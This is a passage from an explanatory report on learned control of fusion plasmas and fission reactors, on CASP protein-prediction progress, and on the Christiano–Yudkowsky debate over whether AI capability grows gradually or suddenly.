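The xᵢ are the marks, the wᵢ are their weights, and α is a negative number. If the network scores 0.9 for current and 0.3 for shape, with equal weights, the plain average is 0.6, but with α = −5 the reward is only 0.33. The network therefore can't get a high reward by doing one thing well and neglecting another. A simulated run that broke an operating limit ended with a large penalty.

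Training used an actor-critic method, which involves two networks. The actor chooses the voltages, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given choice. The actor changes its choices in whatever direction the critic rates more highly, while the critic improves its estimates by comparing them with what happens in the simulator. The aim is to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum:

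r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Degrave and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, to 0.99. At 10,000 steps a second, a reward 10 milliseconds ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one, and one 50 milliseconds ahead counts for less than 1%. The network was therefore learning to do well over tens of milliseconds. People had already planned the rest of the shot as a schedule of targets.

Only the actor has to run on the machine, where it has 50 microseconds to calculate each command. The designers kept it small, at 266,280 adjustable numbers, and gave it no memory of earlier steps. The critic was larger and had a memory, which helped it infer things about the plasma that no single set of readings reveals. Training went much worse with a critic that was about as small as the actor and had no memory. A critic without a memory did not match the original even when it was almost five times the size.

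Training ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days.

### Results on TCV

At the start of each shot, TCV's ordinary controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network. The designers did not adjust the network after training it in simulation. They had set two accuracy standards, a plasma current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of the target and a plasma outline within 2 cm, and the network met both in all of these five tests.

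| Plasma | Why physicists study it | Average shape error | Average current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched, moved and returned to its starting shape | covers the main phases of an ordinary shot | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Very tall (1.9 times as high as wide) | holds heat well | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | ITER is a much larger tokamak under construction in France | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
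| Negative triangularity, a D shape turned the other way | holds heat well without a steep pressure drop at the edge | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| Snowflake, with two crossing points in the magnetic field | spreads the exhaust over several places | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

In another experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas, called "droplets" in the paper, in the vessel at once for the full 200-millisecond test.

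The errors in the table are averages over time. Degrave and colleagues worked out the true plasma shape after each shot with a program accurate to about 1 cm. The errors are precise enough to show that the network produced the intended shapes, but differences of a few millimetres mean little.

When the designers rewarded the network only for holding the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. An engineer would recognise this as a sensible solution, and the network found it even though the reward did not include elongation.

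The designers had nevertheless built a good deal of knowledge about TCV into the training. For example, its power supplies sometimes stick at zero when a coil current changes direction, so the designers added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero. The network then learned to use a higher voltage to get the current through the change. The designers also took the starting states and the ranges for the random values from past experiments. The successful transfer to TCV depended on a simulator that people had fitted to it.

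Degrave and colleagues think that conventional control could probably have held the droplets too, though only with a great deal of engineering work. Their main claim is that learned control reduces this work, because a designer who wants a new shape can change the reward and the targets and retrain the controller.

### The gap between simulator and machine

Tracey and colleagues set out to fix three weaknesses of the 2022 controllers, which were less accurate than conventional ones, left small errors uncorrected for long periods, and took too long to train for each new task.

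The errors persisted because the network had no memory and so couldn't add up its past errors, as the integral term in a PID controller does. Tracey and colleagues borrowed a remedy from conventional control theory. They calculated the average error in the plasma current so far and gave it to the network as an extra input, which greatly reduced the error in simulation.

To improve accuracy, Tracey and colleagues made the reward stricter. This cut the simulated shape error by 65%, from 0.57 to 0.20 cm, on the simple task of holding a fixed shape. Using the strict reward from the start failed on the snowflake, because the network rarely came close enough to the right shape to earn any reward and so had little to learn from. Training first with the lenient reward and then with the strict one cut the error in the position of the crossing points by 57%. The researchers had to discover by trial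 that the two tasks needed different treatment, and they call the design of rewards "an art".

Tracey and colleagues cut training time on one complex task from about 40 hours to 10 by dividing the shot into three pieces and starting some copies of the simulator partway through. Before this change, the network had to complete the early part of the shot before it could train on the difficult part, and the simulator needed roughly five hours to simulate a one-second shot.

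In simulation, the researchers also took a network that had learned a task with the plasma at a particular height and lowered the target without retraining it. The reward, out of 100, fell from 98.5 to 97.3 for a shift of 2 cm, to 84.7 for 10 cm and to 33.5 for 20 cm. Further training helped with the small shift, but for the 20 cm shift, starting from the trained network seemed to be worse than training a new one from scratch. These results suggest that the network had learned to control only a small range of possible plasmas, even within the same vessel.

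The tests on TCV showed how much of the improvement carried over to hardware. For the fixed shape, the average errors were:

| Controller | In simulation | On TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Network from the improved training system | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Same system with a stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The network that performed best in simulation came second on the machine, where its error was almost five times as large as in simulation. Tracey and colleagues suggest this was because the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the training range. This is plausible, but each row is based on a single shot, so ordinary variation between shots could also explain the difference between the last two rows.

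In the snowflake test, the new network cut the error in the crossing points from 3.66 to 1.74 cm. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. Tracey and colleagues concluded that the mismatch between simulator and machine was close to becoming the main limit on accuracy, so better scores in simulation would soon bring little benefit.

Networks can also be trained for this job without reinforcement learning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV using a network design based on a mathematical analysis of the control problem. In simulation, a single such network controlled a diverse set of shapes. If that result holds on the machine, researchers would not need to train a new network for each experiment.

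### A second machine

DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, is nearly twice the size of TCV. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, trained a network in its own simulation of DIII-D and then ran it on the real machine with researchers from the University of California San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the work. "Reconstruction-free" means the network works directly from the magnetic readings, as DeepMind's does, without a separate program to estimate the plasma's shape.

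The company's chief executive, Aleksei Zolotarev, told NS Energy that the controller had completed nine successful discharges. He said that it controlled the plasma's position during transitions between high and low confinement, which abruptly change the plasma's properties. He declined to claim any improvement over existing control before peer review. The company paid for the university staff who took part, so the test was not independent. The result still matters because a different team successfully used the same general approach on a larger machine with different coils.

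*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work by other groups that applied reinforcement learning to the tokamaks EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China and KSTAR in South Korea. At least one of the EXL-50U projects used a simulation calibrated with experimental data. At KSTAR, where the work began before DeepMind's paper, a learning program wrote the commands for controlling pressure in advance, and researchers then tried them on the machine.

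### Learning from past shots

The force balance that determines a plasma's shape is well understood, so a physics simulator is a good place to train a controller to shape the plasma. Other properties are harder to simulate, including how fast different layers of the plasma rotate and when certain instabilities begin. For these, researchers have trained a neural network on records of past experimental runs to predict what the plasma will do next, then used that network as the simulator.

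Degrave and colleagues argue that a controller can't learn from past shots how to make a plasma shape that nobody has made before, because there are few or no records of it. A physics simulator can calculate such a shape, but it may be wrong about processes that physicists don't fully understand. For those processes, the records may be the better guide.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used the second approach at DIII-D. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin, which lets heat escape and can lead to a disruption. High pressure is good for fusion but makes tearing more likely. Seo and colleagues rewarded their controller for high pressure as long as the predicted likelihood of tearing stayed below a threshold. On the machine, the controller kept the predicted likelihood below the threshold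 while the plasma stayed in its high-confinement state. A learned model predicted this likelihood, so the result depends partly on that model's accuracy.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) addresses control of plasma rotation from core to edge, whereas conventional systems control only the average. Sonker and colleagues trained 25 prediction networks on different samples of data from about 18,000 past DIII-D shots. For each of the controller's practice runs, they picked one network at random. Where the networks disagreed, the controller had to handle several possible responses, so it was less able to exploit an error in any one network.

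The controller then ran on DIII-D itself, and Sonker and colleagues call the results promising. They also describe a mismatch between the training data and live operation that they could not remove. The training data contained carefully processed measurements that are available only after a shot, while the controller had to use faster, noisier estimates during a shot. The prediction networks did not learn well when trained on the noisy estimates, so the team added artificial noise instead.

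Researchers have also applied machine learning to the end of a shot, because bringing the plasma current down safely is difficult. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) built a model from physical equations and past data, used it to plan this phase, and tested the plans on the TCV tokamak.

### Five experiments with PACMAN

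Most of these controllers were separate projects, each with its own software for connecting to the machine. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) to provide a common connection at DIII-D. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nuclear Fusion* in July 2026, describes the design.

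PACMAN works in four stages. It first collects measurements and checks them for errors. Learned or conventional models then use the measurements to estimate the state of the plasma or predict what will happen. Controllers turn these estimates and predictions into requests for heating, gas or magnetic fields. The last stage resolves conflicts and applies limits before passing the requests to the machine's lower-level control systems.

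Rothstein and colleagues report five experiments, in which the learned part had very different amounts of control.

| Goal | What the learned part did | What the system adjusted | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, and internal zones that slow heat loss | decided all heating commands | particle beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
| Preventing tearing | estimated the risk | the aim of the microwaves | 0.6 ms |
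| Predicting energy bursts at the plasma's edge | estimated the risk | nothing itself; it passed a warning to another system | 0.2 ms |
| Suppressing waves caused by fast particles | detected the waves | beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Density and rotation from core to edge | converted the measurements into a simpler form | beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

Only the pressure experiment used reinforcement learning to choose the commands. In the tearing experiment, a learned model estimated the probability of tearing, and a rule written by people used that estimate to aim the machine's microwave sources. The first source turned toward the region at risk when the probability passed 10%, and the second did so at 20%. SciTechDaily quotes Hiro Farre Kaga, one of the lead researchers, as saying that the model gave about 200 milliseconds' warning in one experiment. Conventional systems detect tearing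 only after it has begun.

Andrew Rothstein, the other lead researcher, told SciTechDaily that PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. Cycle times ranged from 2 milliseconds for the edge bursts to 50 for the pressure controller. Even the shortest is 20 times as long as the cycle of DeepMind's controller on TCV. Rothstein and colleagues say that PACMAN is unsuitable for the vertical instability, which can ruin a plasma in less than a millisecond. Other systems at DIII-D have to handle that while PACMAN works on slower problems.

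PACMAN speeds up development for researchers. According to Rothstein, building it and installing its first model took months, while the second model took a couple of days. The gain in generality is in the software around the models. The tearing model still can't detect fast-particle waves, and each new task needs a model trained for it.

PACMAN's safety rules are simple and do not depend on learning. If an essential measurement is missing, the controller that needs it sends no command. If requests from two controllers conflict, PACMAN sends neither. Fixed limits apply to every command, regardless of a model's output. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that sending no command can be more dangerous than sending a poor one, and they suggest that a later version could instead shut the plasma down in an orderly way.

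### Comparing controllers without a machine

It is hard to say which of these methods is best because no experiment tested them all on the same plasma. The groups above used different tokamaks, sensors and goals, and often reported only a handful of shots. Protein researchers can send thousands of predictions to CASP, whose assessors can score them all against the same measured structures. But a plasma controller has to run on a machine, where time is scarce and expensive and a bad controller can cause damage.

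*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) presents RL4F, a benchmark for comparing offline reinforcement learning methods. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of records without trying out commands. The first version appeared in June 2026. In December, Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026) reported that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted the benchmark and that it had grown from four tasks to six.

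RL4F replaces the tokamak with 25 prediction networks, much like those Sonker and colleagues used, trained on about 18,000 DIII-D shots. The networks calculated how the plasma would respond to the actual commands from 5,882 shots, given each shot's starting state. This produced 945,828 steps of 20 milliseconds, or a little over five hours of simulated plasma. Each method learns from most of these records. Then, in 300 shots not used in its training, it must make the simulated plasma follow a target that jumps to a new value and back.

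The June version compared 12 methods on four profiles, each showing how a quantity varies from the plasma's core to its edge. The table gives average errors for the best method, a method called RAMBO, and simple imitation of past commands. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Profile | Best method | Its error | RAMBO's error | Error of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | RAMBO | 8.03 | 8.03 | 17.76 |
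| Density | COMBO | 0.691 | 1.583 | 0.860 |
| Temperature | MOPO | 0.193 | 0.655 | 0.323 |
| Pressure | MOPO | 5,199 | 5,358 | 8,775 |

RAMBO, COMBO and MOPO all learn a model of the plasma from the records and then train a controller on it. They differ mainly in how they guard against the model's mistakes. RAMBO trains against unfavourable versions of the model, while MOPO penalises commands whose predicted effects are uncertain. Although all four tasks involve the same machine and controls, success at controlling one property of the plasma was a poor guide to success with another. RAMBO was the best method on rotation but worse than imitation on density and temperature.

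Two features of the design make the results weaker evidence about real machines. The same networks generated the training records and simulated the tokamak in the test, so an error in them affects both and does not lower a method's score. Methods that learn a model may have a further advantage, because in RL4F they used the same kind of network as the simulated tokamak. This may partly explain why one of them came first on every task.

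An earlier comparison also gives reason for doubt. Before their DIII-D experiment, Sonker and colleagues tested 13 methods on rotation control in simulations of three similar shots. MOPO came second to last, and a method called MOBILE was among the best three. In RL4F's rotation task, MOPO came third and MOBILE came last. The two studies used different shots and training data, so both rankings may be correct, but engineers can't use rankings that vary this much to choose a controller for a tokamak.

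RL4F's results come only from simulation, and all its data come from DIII-D. Bao and colleagues say they don't know whether the rankings would hold for another tokamak. A shared benchmark is still an improvement on separate demonstrations, because anyone can rerun it. Testing several of its methods on DIII-D itself, to see whether they rank in the same order, would be much more informative.

### Fission reactors

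A fission reactor poses a different control problem from a fusion plasma. Operators use neutron-absorbing materials to regulate the chain reaction that produces power in its solid or liquid fuel. Ordinary changes in power are much slower than the movements of a plasma, and conventional controllers handle them well. Accidents are rare and have varied causes, and a mistake can have consequences far outside the building.

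Early AI research on reactors concentrated on accidents. In 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, William Nelson of the contractor EG&G Idaho described REACTOR, an expert system meant to help operators diagnose and respond to accidents. It used if-then rules written by people to reason forward from instrument readings to a likely cause, or backward from a suspected cause to the readings that would confirm it.

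REACTOR also had diagrams for accidents that matched none of its rules. These listed the combinations of equipment that could perform an essential function, such as cooling the core. If some equipment failed, the system could look for a combination that still worked, even without knowing what had caused the failure. This let it respond to some unforeseen events, but only because engineers had thought about the plant in advance. REACTOR learned nothing from data and only gave advice. It was still under development when Nelson described it.

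More recent research has applied reinforcement learning to microreactors, which are small reactors intended for remote sites or for use alongside wind and solar power. Automatic control could save their owners a lot of money by reducing the number of staff needed. In 2025, Leo Tunkle and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained neural networks to turn the drums that regulate power in one such design. The networks followed changes in demand more closely than a PID controller in short tests, but the PID controller was more accurate in tests lasting several hours. Those tests were long enough for xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, to have a large effect on the reaction, and the networks had trained only on short runs. All the training and testing used a simplified simulation of the reactor.

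Regulation is another obstacle to using such a controller in an operating plant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules have long allowed only licensed operators to handle a power reactor's controls. Automatic equipment is allowed, including systems that shut the reactor down without an operator, but the plant's owner has to convince the regulator that safety equipment will behave as specified in all the conditions it is designed for. That is difficult to show for a neural network, because engineers don't write out its behaviour in advance. A learned system can more easily serve as an adviser, as REACTOR would have done, because a licensed operator can reject its advice.

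### From one machine to the next

The tokamak experiments settled a question that was open before 2022 by showing that a controller trained only in simulation can run a real plasma without any adjustment on the machine. DeepMind showed this on TCV, a Swiss tokamak, and Next Step Fusion's discharges at DIII-D make it unlikely that the result depended on some peculiarity of TCV. The evidence of reliability is still thin, because a few successful shots can't show that a controller fails less than once in a thousand.

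Nobody in these experiments moved a trained network from one tokamak to another. Degrave and colleagues are confident that their method would work on other machines if engineers configured the simulator for each one, revised the rewards and targets, and trained again. Next Step Fusion estimates that it would need a few weeks to do this for each new machine. Degrave and colleagues add that the new tokamak would need an existing controller to start the plasma. If the tokamak could not tolerate disruptions, it would also need a separate protection system, because their training does not guarantee that the network will avoid them.

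Google DeepMind has started to prepare for a machine of that kind. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company that was building SPARC, a tokamak designed to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. The partners planned, among other things, to use reinforcement learning to look for control strategies before SPARC had run. They are using TORAX, which simulates the spread of heat, particles and current that FGE leaves out. In *TORAX*, Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2024) checked their simulator against an established one and found that the two agreed. The transfer to TCV worked because past shots provided ranges of values, but a new machine has no past shots, so the designers will have to estimate those ranges.

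People would still decide what such a controller is for. In all the tokamak experiments, people chose the targets, wrote the reward or the rule for action, and set limits that the controller could not override. Farre Kaga told SciTechDaily that, however sophisticated the controllers become, "in the end it's a human operator that sets the parameters for that control."

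## Whether the gains came gradually or suddenly

CASP has set the same kind of test every two years since 1994, so its scores form a long record of progress on one hard problem. Plasma control has no comparable record. The protein scores are therefore the main evidence these two cases offer on the claim that AI capability advances gradually, in steady, predictable increments.

The scores clearly rose unevenly. The size of the jumps is harder to determine, because it depends on the unit of measurement and the years used as a baseline.

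### CASP scores as a trend

Gains are easiest to see on the hardest targets, for which no related protein of known structure could serve as a template. On easy targets, groups could adapt a template, so scores were already high and had little room to rise.

For each round, CASP's organisers take the best model that any group submitted for each target and draw a trend line from the easiest targets to the hardest. The hard end of that line is the closest thing in their papers to a consistent series across rounds. It is a different measure from one group's median, but in 2020 the line ended at about 85, close to DeepMind's median of 87.0 on the hardest targets.

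| Year | Score of the best models on the hardest targets (GDT) | Correct predictions of which residues touch |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 35 | – |
| 2012 | little change | 21% |
| 2014 | little change | slightly higher |
| 2016 | noticeably higher | 47% |
| 2018 | just over 60 | 70% |
| 2020 | about 85 | – |
| 2022 | small gain, over all single proteins | – |
| 2024 | almost no gain, over all single proteins | – |

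The 2006 figure has the weakest source. It comes from *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions and infer bound structure in an intrinsically disordered region*, a paper on a laboratory method that mentions CASP only in passing and doesn't say which targets the score covers. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award* describes the plateau up to 2014 and the improvement in 2016. The CASP organisers reported the 2018 and 2020 figures in two papers, both titled *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019 and 2021).

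The last column of the table helps explain the middle one. For about 25 years, researchers had tried to work out which residues touch by looking for columns of a sequence alignment that vary together. But if residue A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C also tend to vary together, even if they are far apart. Older methods examined each pair separately, so they mistook many of these indirect links for contacts. Newer statistical methods considered all pairs at once, and by 2016 they had more than doubled the precision of contact predictions compared with 2012.

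In 2018 several groups raised the accuracy of contact prediction again with deep neural networks, which treated the table of contacts much as other networks treat an image. The networks could also estimate the distance between two residues, whereas the statistical methods could only predict whether they touched. DeepMind's first AlphaFold used these distances to fold the chain and had the most accurate results overall, but its rivals had improved too.

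The rise in 2018 had a precursor visible to anyone following contact prediction, but the rise in 2020 had less of one. Mohammed AlQuraishi, the co-founder of OpenFold, noted in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post written just after the results, that the first AlphaFold had made the best prediction for a third of the targets, while AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97. On some targets, AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 while the next best method scored about 20, which is no better than a random structure.

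Comparisons between rounds are never exact, because the proteins are different each time. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* notes that assessors divide large proteins into units for scoring, but may score two neighbouring parts as one larger and harder unit if any group predicted how they fit together. Better predictions can thus make the test harder and hide some of the progress. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the hardest targets of 2016 and 2018 were about equally difficult, so a change of targets can't explain the first jump.

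### How many years of progress each jump was worth

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, judges whether a technology improved suddenly by fitting a trend to past progress and calculating how many years early the new result arrived. If a machine improves by one unit a year for decades and then gains 30 units in two years, the result is 28 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts looked mainly for jumps of at least ten years, and classed those of more than a hundred years as large.

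It examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs, and found ten events that produced large discontinuities. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain a jump, so the result does not mean that a quarter of all technologies jump. They did most of this work before the 2020 round of CASP and do not appear to have applied the method to protein structure prediction.

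The organisers' papers give no score for the hardest targets in 2016, so this calculation assumes it was 40. On that assumption, the score had risen by 5 points in ten years, or half a point a year. At that rate, the 20 points gained by 2018 would have taken 40 years, and the further 25 gained by 2020 would have taken another 50. Each round took two years, so the jumps would be 38 and 48 years ahead of trend.

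These numbers depend heavily on the baseline data. If the score in 2016 was 45, the earlier rate doubles and the jumps shrink to 13 and 23 years. If the baseline includes 2018, on the grounds that everybody knew about the first AlphaFold by 2020, the rate becomes about 2 points a year and the second jump shrinks to 10 years.

AlQuraishi made a similar calculation at the time and got a much smaller result. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he estimated that 2018 brought nearly two rounds' worth of progress, or between three and four years of progress in two. He was comparing it with the few rounds just before, when progress was already fairly fast because contact prediction was improving. He warned readers to take the estimate "with a mountainful of salt".

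He also thought the problem might be solved in perhaps two more rounds, or four years, if the trend continued with AlphaFold included. It took one round, so AlphaFold 2 was two years early when judged against an informed person's forecast instead of a line through old scores.

### The same record in ångströms

GDT's cut-offs double from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 Å, so the score behaves roughly like a logarithm of the error. If every residue in a prediction were off by the same distance, the prediction would score 25 with an error of 8 Å, 50 with 4 Å, 75 with 2 Å and 100 with 1 Å. Each halving of the error adds 25 points, although the first halving removes 4 Å and the last only 1 Å.

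Charting the same predictions in ångströms therefore gives a different picture. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in 2020 a GDT of 80 corresponded to an error of about 2.5 Å, and a GDT of 90 to about 1.5 Å. If every ten-point drop in GDT multiplies the error by five thirds, as it does between 90 and 80, we can convert the whole series. For the early years this gives about 25 Å in 2006 and 19 Å in 2016. These figures are too rough to take literally, but they are good enough to show how the change of units alters the picture.

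| Period | Change in GDT | Years of earlier progress | Change in error | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | +5 | 10 | −5.6 Å | 10 |
| 2016 to 2018 | +20 | 40 | −12.3 Å | 22 |
| 2018 to 2020 | +25 | 50 | −5.0 Å | 9 |

Measured in GDT, AlphaFold 2's jump is larger than the first jump and far exceeds AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of earlier progress. In ångströms, it is less than half the size of the first and equals nine years of earlier progress, which is below the threshold. Someone could therefore use the ångström chart to argue that AlphaFold 2 continued the earlier trend.

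Neither ångströms nor GDT is the correct unit. A prediction that is off by 19 Å is as useless to a biologist as one that is off by 25 Å, so the ångström chart shows progress in the early years that helped nobody. GDT avoids some of this problem, but there is no special reason to treat it as a measure of usefulness either. Biologists mostly wanted to know whether they could use a prediction in place of a measurement, and by that standard the change between 2018 and 2020 was abrupt.

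### The ceiling

A perfect program would not score 100, because the measured structures used for comparison contain errors. The organisers estimate the practical limit at about 90, the score that trend lines from earlier rounds reached for the easiest targets, where groups had excellent templates. In 2020, the best score was above 90 for about two thirds of the 96 targets. AlQuraishi put the threshold for experimental accuracy higher, at 95, which would leave more room for improvement.

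Some of the remaining differences between predicted and measured structures probably came from errors in the measurements. To measure a structure with X-rays, researchers pack many copies of the protein into a crystal, and the copies can push each other slightly out of shape. One assessor examined 105 residues in regions where even good models differed from the measurement and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring copy in the crystal. For one protein measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, the best predictions fitted part of the raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

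The hardest targets also tended to have the least precise measurements, since well-studied protein families usually produce better crystals. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AlphaFold 2's slightly worse results on hard proteins came from its predictions or from the measurements.

Because of this ceiling, the flat scores since 2020 are not evidence that progress has slowed to its old pace, and the 2020 jump may have been larger than the scores show.

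### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both research the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Yudkowsky had argued for sudden change in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano had argued for gradual change in a 2018 essay, but he still gave sudden change about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the 2021 debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

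Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any invention is usually easier to make and nearly as valuable, so somebody will make it first. He therefore expected that by the time anyone has an extremely powerful AI, other people will have been using fairly powerful ones for years.

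Yudkowsky accepted that inventions have precursors but denied that the precursors have a proportionate effect. For example, he wrote that the first version of AlphaFold foreshadowed the second, but only AlphaFold 2 was "good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein conformations". He made the same point about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go. He thought it added little to existing AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

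The CASP record on proteins supports what he says. The improvement from 60 to 85 was no larger than the field's improvement between 2006 and 2018, but it made the best predictions accurate enough to compete with laboratory results. AI Impacts found the same pattern in several of its historical cases. Aeroplanes had improved steadily for years before one first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919. The record time for a crossing then fell abruptly, because even a poor aeroplane is much faster than a ship.

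Christiano responds that jumps happen mostly where few people have invested. When a task is worth a great deal of money, many people look for improvements, and they find the easy ones early. A new approach can still overtake an old one, but it generally starts out worse and attracts attention before it pulls ahead, so observers can see it catching up. Surprises can still happen in small fields, but he wrote that the scale at which they happen becomes "smaller and smaller relative to the scale of the field".

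Protein structure prediction was not a small field by number of competitors, but it probably was by spending. Ninety-eight groups took part in CASP in 2018 and 97 in 2020, and many had been working on the problem for decades. Most of them were university laboratories, while DeepMind was a company with a dedicated team and far more computing power. Christiano could also point out that by 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and that their fully automatic programs did about as well as the best entries of 2018. Without DeepMind, CASP results would still have improved quickly, though less startlingly.

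One critic of Christiano's argument objected that it depends on how one defines a field. Many researchers worked on protein structure prediction, but almost none used deep learning for it until about 2016. Defining the field as "AI for science" would give yet another answer. A defender of gradual progress can therefore choose a definition after the fact that makes the field look neglected if progress jumped, or crowded if it was smooth.

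A reasonable reply is that how narrowly the field is defined should matter. A narrower field has fewer people in it and its progress depends more on a single discovery, so Christiano's model predicts jumps in narrow fields and smooth progress in broad ones. But this makes the model testable only if someone names the field and estimates the investment in it beforehand, and the argument about AlphaFold came a year after the result.

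The choice of examples has a similar effect. Yudkowsky's list included AlphaGo, AlphaFold, the first nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano preferred chess engines, computers, ships and the growth of the world economy. Programs eventually beat every human player at both chess and Go, yet chess is an example of gradual progress and Go of sudden progress. Alexander calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis" and thinks neither man entirely avoided it.

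AlphaFold is at most fairly weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. Yudkowsky's view makes a jump like this likely, while Christiano's makes it somewhat less likely but still unsurprising in a field with little money in it.

### No comparable record for plasma control

The available results can't show whether control of fusion plasmas improved gradually or suddenly, because that would require measurements of the same task, made in the same way, at several dates. The separate tokamak experiments don't provide such measurements, and the shared benchmark RL4F has existed only since June 2026.

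The closest thing to a series of measurements over time is DeepMind's comparison of an earlier and an improved network on the TCV tokamak, but one shot from each network isn't enough to distinguish a trend from a jump. The comparison also leaves out conventional controllers, which were more accurate at first, so a chart that included them might show the celebrated 2022 result as a step backward in accuracy.

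DeepMind's main claim was that its method saved engineers' labour, not that it was more accurate. We can't tell whether that labour fell suddenly without records of the hours engineers spent on each new plasma shape before and after 2022, and no one seems to have published any.

### From one field to general capability

Even a clear jump in one field does not imply that general capability will jump, because jumps in different fields tend to come at different times. In CASP, scores for single proteins leapt in 2018 and 2020. Scores for complexes of several proteins had improved little by 2020 and leapt in 2022, and scores for RNA have not leapt. An average of the three would have risen more evenly than any one of them.

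The more tasks an average covers, the less it shows sudden gains on any one of them. Suppose a machine's score on each of 20 tasks stays at zero for years and then jumps to 100 overnight. If one task makes this jump every six months, the average rises by a steady 10 points a year, and a chart of the average doesn't show that the gain on each task was sudden.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines general-purpose models' scores on many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year over the first period and 16 over the second. Epoch estimates that progress sped up in April 2024 and has been about 90% faster since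 then. The index therefore shows faster growth rather than a sudden jump, but a forecast that extended the pre-2024 trend would now be well below the actual score.

The index is not a plain average. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (C − D)))

The constant k sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and k = 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. If the index rose at a steady 15 points a year, the best models would go from 12% to 88% in 16 months. The formula therefore predicts sudden gains on single benchmarks even when capability grows steadily. However, whether growth counts as steady depends on Epoch's choice of scale,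 as it did with GDT and ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 could not have affected this index because it only predicts protein structures, and the index's benchmarks are for models that answer questions or write programs. The index's smooth trend is therefore compatible with the jump in CASP scores.

Average performance across tasks rises smoothly only if the jumps on individual tasks are roughly independent. If a single discovery improved performance on most tasks at once, the average would jump too. The 2022 gain on protein complexes is a small example of this, because it came from the same methods as the earlier gain on single proteins. An average that gives every task equal weight can also mislead, since one task may matter far more than the rest.

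Yudkowsky believes that a discovery of the broad kind is possible, and his main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet humans can do mathematics, build reactors and fly to the Moon, none of which their ancestors were selected for. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for the ability to produce technology, so an easy change that made an animal far better at it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and would not leave such a change unused for long. AlphaFold does not settle this disagreement, because the change that made it so much better at proteins did not make it better at anything unrelated to molecules.

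## How much of each system is general method and how much was built for the task

AlphaFold 2 works only on molecules, but the methods DeepMind used to build it may be useful for much more. This transfer claim depends on what the program is made of. If its main parts are ones researchers use on many kinds of problems, AlphaFold 2 is another sign that those parts work widely. If it succeeded because of parts that make sense only for proteins, it mainly shows that DeepMind is good at designing such parts. The same reasoning applies to the plasma controller on the TCV tokamak.

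### The parts of the two systems

| System | Component | Used across AI or made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's numbers | across AI |
| AlphaFold 2 | Attention, which combines parts of the input according to learned weights | across AI, especially in language models |
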